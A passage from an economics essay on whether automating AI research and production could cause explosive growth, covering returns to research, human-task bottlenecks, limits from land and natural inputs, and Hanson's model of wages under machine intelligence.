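|---|---|
| Whole US economy | about 0.33 |
| Whole US economy, without declining ability | about 0.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Efficiency of AI research systems | 1.07 (range 0.45–2.52) |
| Three subfields of AI research | 1.2–1.9 (central estimates) |
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 |
| Linear programming | 0.25–3.10 |
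| Solvers for logic problems | 1.28–6.90 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

The semiconductor figure is probably too high. It comes from dividing one growth rate by another, a shortcut that *Estimating Idea Production* found likely to overstate returns substantially in chess. It also leaves out research in other industries that improved chips. The ranges for software are so wide that most include values above and below 1.

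Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and there were no other obstacles. Tadepalli adds that AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, as well as become more efficient. Greater efficiency alone leaves those tasks as a bottleneck, and taking over more tasks without it spreads a fixed number of computers more thinly. Returns to both must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only just above 1 for efficiency, and progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be a further bottleneck.

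AI companies are some way from full automation. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

### Why automated research may not be enough

Better AI software does not by itself produce more steel or housing. For the economy as a whole, r = 1/3, so automated research cannot sustain exponential growth with a constant population. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, automating research raises long-run technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, according to Trammell and Korinek's formulas.

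Technological progress could still surge temporarily. If software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. But with r = 1/3, a lasting hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology only 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise be.

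Other obstacles might hold research back even if r were higher. Some experiments have to follow one another, so extra researchers cannot shorten the sequence. If research depends on what people and firms learn from producing things, it cannot run far ahead of production. Companies may also invest less in inventions that a rival will soon make obsolete. But AI systems may duplicate less work than people do, since a laboratory can build one larger system instead of many separate ones.

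Two recent papers co-written by Anton Korinek reach very different results. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the US economy up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year, yet faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent in total, because research still depends on physical tasks. They call this productivity gain a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

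*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. The result depends on how strongly the fields help one another and, if some tasks remain bottlenecks, on how fast automation advances.

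Physical production also strengthens the case for acceleration in AI itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50 per cent that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and 80 per cent for producing more chips alone. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense because new ideas get harder to find, while a second chip factory is no harder to design than the first.

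Automating production as well as research makes the condition for hyperbolic growth much easier to meet. *Explosive growth from AI automation* shows that r and the exponent on capital in production then need to add up to more than 1. With r = 0.32, the exponent must exceed 0.68. Ordinary capital, with an exponent of about a third, falls well short. If capital includes machines that do all the work, the exponent is close to 1, after subtracting land's share. An r of 0.32 is therefore high enough when production is automated too, though it is too low when only research is automated. Trammell and Korinek point out that automated research could matter most by bringing forward the automation of production.

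### The premises of the argument

The case for rapid growth rests on seven premises. Fast exponential growth needs the first six, and growth that keeps accelerating needs the seventh as well.

1. Machines can do every task involved in making more machines, at a lower cost than people. The objection that some tasks will still need people attacks this premise. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after the automation of the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. For consumption to grow as fast as the number of machines, automation must extend to consumer goods and services too.
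2. Today's economy can build a large enough first generation of these machines. Critics can reply that existing factories, chip plants and skilled workers would limit production for years.
3. Machines reproduce themselves quickly, so A is high. Long construction lags, long energy payback times and a high capital–output ratio would all count against this.
4. A stays high as machines multiply. The Malthusian objection applies here: with fixed land, energy or minerals, each additional machine would eventually add less than the one before.
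5. Owners reinvest a large share of output. In the AK model the interest rate equals A, so saving is well rewarded, but people who expect to be much richer may prefer to spend now.
6. Customers want the output, and governments allow firms to produce it. Weak demand, planning rules or a deliberate decision to slow down could each make this premise false.
7. Research keeps raising A. The objection is that ideas get harder to find, and physical laws may limit how fast any machine can build another.

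## If some tasks still need people

Growth theorists who expect output to keep growing slowly mostly dispute the first of these premises, arguing that some tasks will still need people. Aghion, Jones and Jones modeled this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter. One of the Joneses, Charles Jones, also proposed that ideas get harder to find.

### The ceiling on output

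In the model, production requires many tasks, all of them essential. Machines do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is below 1, so the tasks are complements, and a large amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

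Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks, and all the workers gather in the remainder. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital, each human task gets L/(1−b) workers, and output is

Y = [b·(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)·(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε−1)/ε

Since ε is below 1, ρ is negative. As capital becomes unlimited, (K/b)^ρ shrinks to zero and the first term vanishes, which leaves

Y = (1−b)^((1−ρ)/ρ)·L

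The economy cannot produce more than this, no matter how many machines it builds. If people did everything, b would be 0 and output would be L, so the factor in front of L is the largest possible gain over an economy without machines.

If b = 0.95 and tasks are strict complements, meaning each unit of output needs one unit of every task, the exponent is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.05, or 20 times the output of an all-human economy. For example, if twenty workers each do one of twenty tasks and machines take over nineteen of them, everyone can move to the last task and output rises 20-fold. With ε = 0.5, the exponent is −2 and the ceiling is 400-fold, because the economy can produce with relatively less of the human task when it has plenty of everything else.

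The ceiling has little effect until output gets close to it. With ε = 0.5 and one unit of capital per worker, output per worker is 1.1. A hundredfold increase in capital raises it to 87, so output grows almost in proportion to capital, as in the AK model. A second hundredfold increase raises it only to 386. The 5 per cent of tasks that people do would hardly slow the first six doublings of output, but would then almost stop growth.

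### Cost disease

Spending moves towards the human tasks well before output stops growing. In the same example, people's tasks take 0.3 per cent of spending at first, 22 per cent once capital has grown a hundredfold, and 97 per cent after a second hundredfold increase. Whatever machines do becomes very cheap, and buyers don't increase their purchases enough to offset the fall in price. Economists call this cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending, so they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

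Jones and Tonetti (2026) give computers as a recent example in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers as a factor of production fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

Automation counteracts cost disease, since each newly automated task leaves the slow part of the economy and joins the fast part. Aghion and colleagues show that the two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises at a rate of x/(1−ε) and growth is steady. In their simulation, capital's share of income settles at around a third even though people do a shrinking fraction of the tasks. This could explain why two centuries of automation have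 not produced a lasting rise in growth rates. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer another explanation, in which people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, so b would not rise at all.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti applied the task model to the US economy. They used official figures on output, capital, labour and income shares for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per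 cent in 2023. In an average year, they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did.

They set ε to 0.3, the average in a review of many studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Automation at 1.7 per cent a year then raises the ceiling by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year. The official figures imply that it rose by 2.3 per cent a year. Automation therefore accounts for the whole rise, leaving −0.1 per cent a year for everything else, including people getting better at their tasks.

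Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain, grew by 1.2 per cent a year. If people contributed nothing to this growth, all of it must have come from better machines. Capital received about 35 per cent of income, so machines must have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. This figure is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

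In this account, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes over the following decades as the machine keeps improving, which a worker would not have done.

To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth. The machines of 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 per cent. Further improvements to them would then hardly have mattered. If automation had stopped in 1950, agriculture would have lost 28 per cent of its productivity growth. If it had stopped in 1987, the computer industry would have lost 20 per cent, and the other three industries 50 to 57 per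 cent.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half as high, improvement in people and other sources could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of productivity growth, and the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The choice of ε matters less, since the loss from freezing automation is still at least 57 per cent with ε = 0.1.

The numbers have also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti estimated the advantage of machines at 5 points or more across the sectors they studied, and in March at 3 or more. A summary of their February seminar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation. The 87 per cent comes from the March draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. They published a newer version in November.

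### Simulated futures

The March draft also extends the model into the future and lets automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. Jones and Tonetti ran it with two rates of machine improvement. In the slower case, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they had in private business. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, with an advantage of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

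In the faster case, income never becomes infinite if 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated. Growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the slower case, the first 75 years look the same whether machines can eventually do all tasks or only 97 per cent of them.

Growth explodes in the model if a measure of feedback, which combines the returns to research with the gains from automation, exceeds 1. This measure is 2.06 in the faster case and 0.95 in the slower one. In the slower case, growth would approach 19 per cent a year, but so slowly that nobody alive today would see it. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a modest error in the data could mean that the slower case is explosive too, though the explosion would still be far off.

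Other economists who think bottlenecks will matter expect faster growth than in the slower case. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and 4–5 per cent is a more reasonable expectation, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. Coey (2026) says in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two camps differ largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint.

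### Replies to the objection

In a blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor replies that AI has broken the historical trend. Earlier machines each did one job, whereas AI systems can transfer what they learn from one task to another. Most of Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The fastest path in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which Bayesian Investor describes as using an elasticity of 0.2, reaches 13 per cent by then.

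The post argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. The algebra supports this for labour, because L drops out of the formula when b reaches 1. If energy were the scarce input instead, it would limit output in the same way. The evidence for the date is weaker. It comes mostly from the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete on a computer, and the post extends the pattern to physical work, where factory robots in late 2026 still mostly move things.

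Another reply is that freed workers can fill the remaining tasks, which makes a large difference to some of Jones and Tonetti's simpler calculations. In one, machines do all cognitive work, a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, and output rises by only 18 per cent, but the former office workers are left idle. If they made up half the workforce and all moved to the remaining jobs, the gain would be 48 per cent. If capital then became unlimited as well, output would be 3.2 times its original level. These figures assume that former office workers do their new jobs as well as the people already in them, so the true gain would be smaller, at least until they had retrained. The reply doesn't affect the simulated futures, in which workers already move to the remaining tasks.

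One could also accept the ceiling and argue that a 20-fold rise would itself transform the world, since British output per hour took two centuries after 1780 to rise by about that much. But that rise is measured from an economy in which people do everything, so if machines already do 81 per cent of tasks, part of the gain has already happened. Going from 81 to 95 per cent shrinks the human share from 19 to 5 per cent, which raises the ceiling only 3.8-fold if tasks are strict complements. With higher elasticities the gain is larger, partly because today's economy is further below its own ceiling.

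| Elasticity between tasks | Ceiling at 95% automation, compared with an all-human economy | Ceiling at 95%, compared with today | Ceiling at 99%, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 20 times | 3.8 times | 19 times |
| 0.2 | 42 times | 6 times | 45 times |
| 0.3 | 72 times | 8.5 times | 85 times |
| 0.5 | 400 times | 25 times | 620 times |

If ChatGPT overestimated how much machines do today, more of the gain is still to come. The first figure in the third column would be 10 instead of 3.8 if only half of tasks were automated now.

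Even the smaller gains could bring very fast growth for a time, because a ceiling on output does not limit how quickly output can rise towards it. An 8.5-fold rise would take about 107 years at 2 per cent a year. If automation reached 95 per cent and the necessary capital existed within 15 years, growth would instead average 14 per cent a year. Growth is similar in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which requires AI to do only about half of today's cognitive work.

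### Human tasks in making machines

A task can limit GDP without limiting the production of machines, as in the economy that automates only its capital goods. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for decades: looking after a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold down consumption, and cost disease would give teachers a growing share of spending.

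Only one of the five examples, the rewiring, is physical work on the kind of structure that industry uses, and an expanding economy could build new factories instead of renovating old ones. In mining, construction and machine-building, the hardest tasks to automate are probably those that come up rarely, differ each time and involve awkward spaces. Mines might still need people to clear a jammed crusher or repair a conveyor underground. Building sites might need them to deal with unexpected ground conditions and connect pipes and cables in tight spaces. Machine factories might need them to fit flexible wiring, align precision parts and trace the cause of an unfamiliar fault.

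Rare tasks also produce little data for machines to learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines improve at a task by gathering data from it. In this model, when tasks are complements, capital flows disproportionately to those with the least data, which helps them catch up. The last tasks still take a long time to automate, because the human share falls as a power of time. For instance, if the share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 10 per cent after ten years, it would reach 1 per cent only after a hundred. When capital can also accumulate, growth is explosive even though the last tasks are automated slowly.

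Engineers can sometimes remove a difficult task instead of automating it. Printed circuit boards replaced most of the hand wiring in electronics, and a building made from factory-built modules needs less work in cramped spaces on site. Diagnosis and repair are harder to eliminate, since every new kind of machine can fail in new ways.

How soon such tasks would limit the production of machines depends on how many people could do them. Suppose industries that make capital goods employ a tenth of all workers, and that each machine comes to need 5 per cent of the human hours it needs today. The existing staff could then support 20 times as much production. If all other workers joined them, production could rise 200-fold. That is 7.6 doublings, which would take 27 years if production doubled every 3.5 years. If outsiders could not learn the skills needed for the remaining work, production would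 reach its limit at 20 times today's level, after 15 years. After that, it could keep doubling every 3.5 years only if the human hours needed per machine also halved every 3.5 years.

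## If land and other natural inputs stay fixed

Once machines can do the remaining tasks that only humans can do, labour no longer limits production, but machines still need sites, energy and minerals, as Malthus's workers needed land. How soon these inputs would limit production depends mainly on their share of income and the elasticity of substitution between them and machines.

### Malthus's formula with machines in place of people

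Trammell and Korinek add land to their growth model as follows:

Y = A·F(K,L)^α·W^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, as in Malthus's model; W is the fixed amount of land; and F(K,L) combines machines and workers into one input. Machines and workers together receive the share α of income, and landowners receive 1−α. Before full automation, the fixed workforce limits the growth of F. Afterwards, machines can do the workers' jobs, so F grows in proportion to the number of machines.

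If people save a constant fraction of output, the number of machines eventually grows at the same rate as output, g. Better technology contributes g_A to the growth of output, and additional machines contribute α·g. So g = g_A + α·g, which gives

g = g_A/(1−α)

This is the growth rate of a Malthusian population, with machines in place of people and constant output per machine in place of constant income per head. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models humans and machines as two Malthusian populations. Each population's growth rate depends on the goods available per member, and both rely on the same fixed supply of land and energy.

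The formula gives much faster growth after automation. Today land and the workforce are both fixed inputs, so the exponent is capital's, about 1/3. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output then grows by 1.5 per cent a year and doubles every 46 years. If machines can replace workers and land receives 5 per cent of income, the exponent is 0.95. With the same improvement in technology, output then grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles every 3.5 years.

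The economy may take a long time to reach that rate. If rising wages alone made robots profitable and the economy starts out growing by 2 per cent a year, the number of machines will be growing by 5.5 per cent a year after 50 years and by 9 per cent after 100. In the first decades, how fast machines can build machines matters far more than land.

### If technology stops improving

We can isolate the effect of land by assuming that technology never improves again. Output per machine and the return on building another machine are then both proportional to K^(−0.05). A thousandfold increase in machines cuts the return by 29 per cent, and a millionfold increase halves it. The table shows the earlier economy that reinvests half its output, loses 5 per cent of its machines to wear each year and initially grows at 20 per cent.

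| Increase in machines | Output per machine, compared with the start | Yearly growth in the number of machines | Years needed | Years needed if land were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000-fold | 71% | 12.7% | 44 | 35 |
| 1 million-fold | 50% | 7.5% | 114 | 69 |
| 1 billion-fold | 35% | 3.9% | 242 | 104 |

Growth eventually stops, as it did for Malthus's population. When output per machine has fallen to a fifth of its starting level, all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. By then there are about 95 trillion times as many machines as at the start. Machines of today's weight would outweigh the Earth long before they became that numerous, so the formula must fail well before growth stops.

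### When machines cannot make up for land

The model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between land and everything else, so output has no ceiling. Below 1 it does. If θ is land's share of income at the start and σ is the elasticity, output can never exceed

(1/θ)^(σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level, however many machines people build. With a 5 per cent share and an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 20 times. At an elasticity of 0.25 it is only 2.7 times.

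| Elasticity between land and machines | Ceiling on output | Output after a 1,000-fold increase in machines | Land's share of income by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 19.6 times | 98% |
| 0.75 | 8,000 times | 330 times | 34% |
| 1 | none | 710 times | 5% |
| 2 | none | 910 times | 0.2% |

(Human tasks allowed a 400-fold rise at an elasticity of 0.5, although people did 5 per cent of the tasks. Those tasks took only 0.3 per cent of spending at first, whereas land here starts with 5 per cent of income.)

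An economy can still grow fast before it reaches a low limit. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same saving and depreciation as before, output rises tenfold in about 20 years without any new technology. It stops growing at about 16 times its starting level, or sooner if falling returns discourage investors.

Improving technology raises the ceiling, but its effect on growth is no longer multiplied as it is at an elasticity of 1. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the elasticity is even slightly below 1, long-run growth is 1 per cent a year, so output eventually doubles every 69 years. At an elasticity of exactly 1, growth is 20 per cent a year and output doubles every few years.

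### What landowners would receive

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, call this outcome the "return of scarcity". Machines make labour reproducible, so the inputs that nobody can reproduce eventually limit growth, and their owners collect the gains. If the elasticity is below 1, land's share of income rises towards 100 per cent, just as the share of human tasks rises in cost disease.

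Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and total income starts at 100, of which landowners receive 5 and machine owners 95. When there are 19 times as many machines, total income is 1,000 and each group receives 500. Landowners then receive 100 times their original income without having built anything. Machine owners receive only about five times theirs, and if they build still more machines, their total income falls. Workers could end up with less than they started with, since they would have to compete with machines on cost.

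At an elasticity of 1, landowners keep their 5 per cent share, so their rents grow as fast as the economy, by 20 per cent a year in the earlier example. Land can also become scarce as a consumer good. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that even if production needed no land, rich owners could outbid workers for housing near city centres.

They also argue that governments could tax these gains without reducing output, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land available. The revenue could compensate people who lose from automation. The argument is strongest for bare land. Part of the value of a farm or mine comes from drainage or exploration, and taxing that part would discourage such work.

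Rising rents would also change what inventors work on. When rent makes up most income, methods that save land are the most profitable to develop. In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, all technological progress eventually becomes land-saving, and its pace determines the economy's long-run growth rate.

### How small is the natural share?

The 5 per cent figure has fairly good support for today's economy. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) added up the world's income from energy and mineral deposits, timber, cropland and pasture. The total has stayed below 5 per cent of GDP since 1970, with no trend, while world population has doubled. In 2019, the total was about 3 per cent of GDP.

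Natural inputs' share of income is much higher in many developing countries, where Weil and Wilde put it at about 30 per cent in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?* They estimate that halving such a country's population would raise income per person by 26 per cent.

These differences matter because the growth formula divides by the share. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, long-run growth is 33 per cent a year with a share of 3 per cent, but 3.3 per cent with a share of 30 per cent.

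Natural inputs would probably take a larger share of income in an economy of self-replicating machines than they do on average today. Most spending in rich countries goes on services, which need few raw materials. An economy that devoted half its output to building machines, factories and power plants would use more metal and energy per dollar. If natural inputs took 10 per cent of its income, long-run growth would be 10 per cent a year, half the rate in the main example.

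Eden and Kuruc also leave out urban land, which can be very expensive. They argue that people can create more of it by building cities, and that its price mostly reflects the structures and people nearby. This seems reasonable for factories, most of which don't need to be in a city centre. They also leave out anything that has no price, such as a stable climate or the natural purification of water, which is a more serious omission. Weil and Wilde acknowledge that their measures understate such services.

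A low share is also weak evidence about how much scarcity would limit output if each machine had a thousandth of the natural inputs it has today. The share measures what a little more land or ore would add to output now, when both are fairly plentiful. A share of 3 per cent means that 1 per cent more natural inputs would raise output by about 0.03 per cent.

### How easily can machines replace land?

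That depends on the elasticity, and the evidence on it is much weaker. Wilde notes that few estimates exist and that most models assume a value of 1 for convenience. Trammell and Korinek choose 1 as a compromise. They think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, but that assuming natural inputs cause no drag would be optimistic.

Eden and Kuruc infer the elasticity from the same figures they use for the share. Since 1970, labour and capital have grown considerably faster than the use of farmland, timber, fresh water and other natural inputs. This growing relative scarcity should have raised the share of income going to natural inputs if the elasticity were below 1, and lowered it if the elasticity were above 1. The share neither rose nor fell, which suggests a value near 1. However, within the United States, China and India, the share fell as the economy developed.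 By the same reasoning, this suggests a value above 1, although Eden and Kuruc conclude the opposite in a note.

Higher estimates come from comparing countries. Weil and Wilde found that natural inputs receive a smaller share of income in richer countries, and estimated an elasticity of around 2. William Nordhaus and James Tobin had obtained 2.02 in 1972 from American data for 1909 to 1958. At that value, land would hardly slow self-replicating machines. But two of Weil and Wilde's six estimates are too imprecise to be useful. Rich countries also look less dependent on land than they are because they can import food and metals, which the world as a whole cannot do.

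Estimates for pre-industrial England are less encouraging. *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?* (Wilde 2012) used the timing of plagues, which changed the number of workers but not the amount of land, and found an elasticity significantly below 1. It also found that denser populations developed more land-saving methods. These estimates show that land can be hard to replace, but they come from a farming economy and are a poor guide to the exact value for a modern one.

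Natural inputs may be hard to replace with any given technology, but people may invent ways around shortages, which would fit both the English and the modern evidence. Bouscasse and colleagues inferred from rents that land became less important in English production, since rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew very rapidly. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* similarly takes stable resource prices alongside rising productivity as evidence that people can use inputs more efficiently or combine them differently. Eden and Kuruc accept that natural inputs' share of income can stay stable despite a low short-run elasticity of substitution if technology keeps reducing the need for those inputs.

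If this explanation is right, scarcity could be a problem for a fast-growing machine economy. Since 1970, inventors have had decades to offset a gradual rise in scarcity. If the number of machines doubled every 3.5 years, land-saving inventions would have to arrive many times faster to have the same effect. Automated research might supply them, but past data cannot show that it would.

Eden and Kuruc have little confidence in extrapolating to much larger populations. They asked whether a somewhat larger or smaller human population would be richer, and their conclusion is robust for that purpose. If natural inputs fell by half relative to labour and capital, the natural share would rise from 3 to 30 per cent only if the elasticity were about 0.21 or less. After a thousandfold increase in machines, the same formula gives that rise for any elasticity below about 0.72. The data do not rule out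 such a value at that scale.

### Would the limit arrive in time to prevent fast growth?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accept that some fixed input must eventually stop output from growing, but they think this is unlikely to happen before growth reaches 30 per cent a year.

Growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era. By one count, the slowdown in population growth is the only new bottleneck to appear in that time. A simple statistical rule based on this record gives a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. This is a rough starting point, since it relies on a single event.

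Their more specific evidence gives a lower figure. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and energy use has even more room to expand. They conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if each unit still needed as much land and energy as it does now. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26 per cent a year, so growth could pass 30 per cent for part of that time.

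Their condition for accelerating growth with automated research is that the exponent on capital exceeds 0.68. This would fail only if natural inputs received more than 32 per cent of income, about ten times their present share. But that share could rise as machines multiply. If it started at 5 per cent and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, it would pass 32 per cent once the number of machines had increased ninefold.

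Their conclusion therefore depends on the elasticity not being very low, but it can hold even if land is important. At 30 per cent annual growth, output would take about 11 years to reach a ceiling of 20 times its starting level, and less than four to reach a ceiling of 2.7 times.

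## What happens to wages and to income per machine

Malthus claimed that land limits total output, and also that people multiply until their incomes fall to subsistence. An economy of machines could expand a thousandfold before land stopped its growth, but income per machine might still fall every year, and so might the wages of people who compete with the machines for work.

### Hanson's model

Hanson circulated a model of this in 1998 and revised it in 2001 as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output is

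Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of H people and U machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. An ordinary computer makes workers more productive, while an intelligent machine replaces one.

Both kinds of machine cost P, which falls steadily. While P is high, nobody builds intelligent machines, and the wage is αY/H, so it rises with output per person. Eventually P falls far enough for an intelligent machine to earn back its cost. Investors then build as many as will pay, and people and machines earn the same for the same work:

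wage = (I + c)·P

Here I is the interest rate and c is the yearly rate at which machines lose value because newer ones are cheaper. An investor has to recover both. If I and c are constant, wages fall at the same rate as the price of a machine.

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with human population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, technology by 1 per cent, and computer prices halving every two years.

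| | Before intelligent machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time of output | 16 years | 18 months |
| Growth of the workforce, including machines | 1.5% | 80% |
| Wages | rise by 2.8% a year | halve every two years |

The workforce doubles about every ten months, much faster than output, so output per worker falls. Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 per cent. The shortfall of 0.23 from 1 has the same effect as a large share for land.

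Malthus's second claim therefore holds for machines in this model, except that better technology lowers their subsistence income, whereas it left a Malthusian population's unchanged. A machine's subsistence income is the cost of making it, so income per machine can keep falling as long as machines keep getting cheaper.

Nearly all the extra growth also comes from falling computer prices. If the computer price P is constant, Hanson's formula gives growth of only 4.3 per cent a year after the transition, and wages stay flat. In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian point out that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. If computer prices fell by 8 per cent a year, growth would be about 14 per cent. Progress in the chips used for AI has lasted longer, but a robot also contains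 motors and steel, which have never become cheaper nearly as fast as computers have.

Hanson also tried a version in which customers insist on human service in some jobs. If 5 per cent of income keeps going to those jobs, output doubles every 27 months and wages rise along with output per person, by about 30 per cent a year. In a third version, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Wages rise as long as output per person grows faster than the human share of jobs shrinks. In one example, machines go from a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in only four years.

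### The cost of a machine as a ceiling on wages

A hypothetical robot shows how competition sets the wage. It costs $30,000, lasts three years and works all 8,760 hours of the year. Investors demand a return of 50 per cent a year, because the economy is growing very fast. Interest comes to $15,000 a year and wear to $10,000, or $2.85 an hour in total before energy and computing. (A loan repaid in three equal yearly instalments would cost slightly less, about $2.43 an hour.)

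If robots earned $5 an hour, investors would build more of them until the rate came down. If robots earned $2, nobody would replace the worn-out ones until the rate went back up. An employer would not pay a person more than $2.85 an hour plus the robot's running costs for work the robot does equally well. A person working 2,000 hours a year at $2.85 an hour would earn $5,700.

The wage ceiling doubles if the robot takes twice as long as a person to do the same job. It drops to $1.31 if investors accept a return of 5 per cent, so the high interest rates of a fast-growing economy give workers some protection. The living standard of someone earning $2.85 an hour would depend on prices. Robots would make many goods cheaper, but probably not land for housing.

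Cheaper robots can lower wages even when land is unlimited. In the earlier calculation for the United States, robots become worth building at a price of about $850,000, when capital returns 14 per cent a year. A robot and an average worker then each earn about $117,000 a year. If the price of robots falls eightfold, the return on capital quadruples, so the worker and the robot each earn half as much. The general level of technology would have to double to restore the old wage.

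Wages fall in this example because investors move money into robots and out of the equipment that made workers productive. Trammell and Korinek call such technology labour-depleting. Acemoglu (2024) explains that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling all inputs doubles output), more capital raises wages unless it also changes the techniques firms use.

Caselli and Manning are more optimistic in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019). On assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers, and average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. Cheaper ordinary machines help workers if the return on investment stays the same, because investors then don't keep the savings. In the American example, however, the return quadruples and the gain goes to investors.

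### When wages rise instead

If robots become more numerous but not better or cheaper, they do not necessarily hurt workers. Trammell and Korinek compare such robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, trade between the two groups raises the total wages of the existing workers, although wages fall in some occupations.

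When machines are perfect substitutes for people and land is unlimited, wages stay constant or grow only as fast as people themselves become more productive, which is slow. When machines are imperfect substitutes, wages rise with output, because plentiful machines make scarce human labor more valuable.

A fixed amount of land makes this harder. Let α now stand for the combined income share of machines and workers, as in the land model, and let ρ = (ε−1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution between machines and people. If output grows only through more or better machines, wages are proportional to

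Y^(1−ρ/α)

Wages rise only if α > ρ, or equivalently, if the elasticity ε is less than 1 divided by land's share of income. The elasticity must be below 20 if land's share is 5 per cent, and below 3.3 if it is 30 per cent. The table shows how much wages change each time output doubles.

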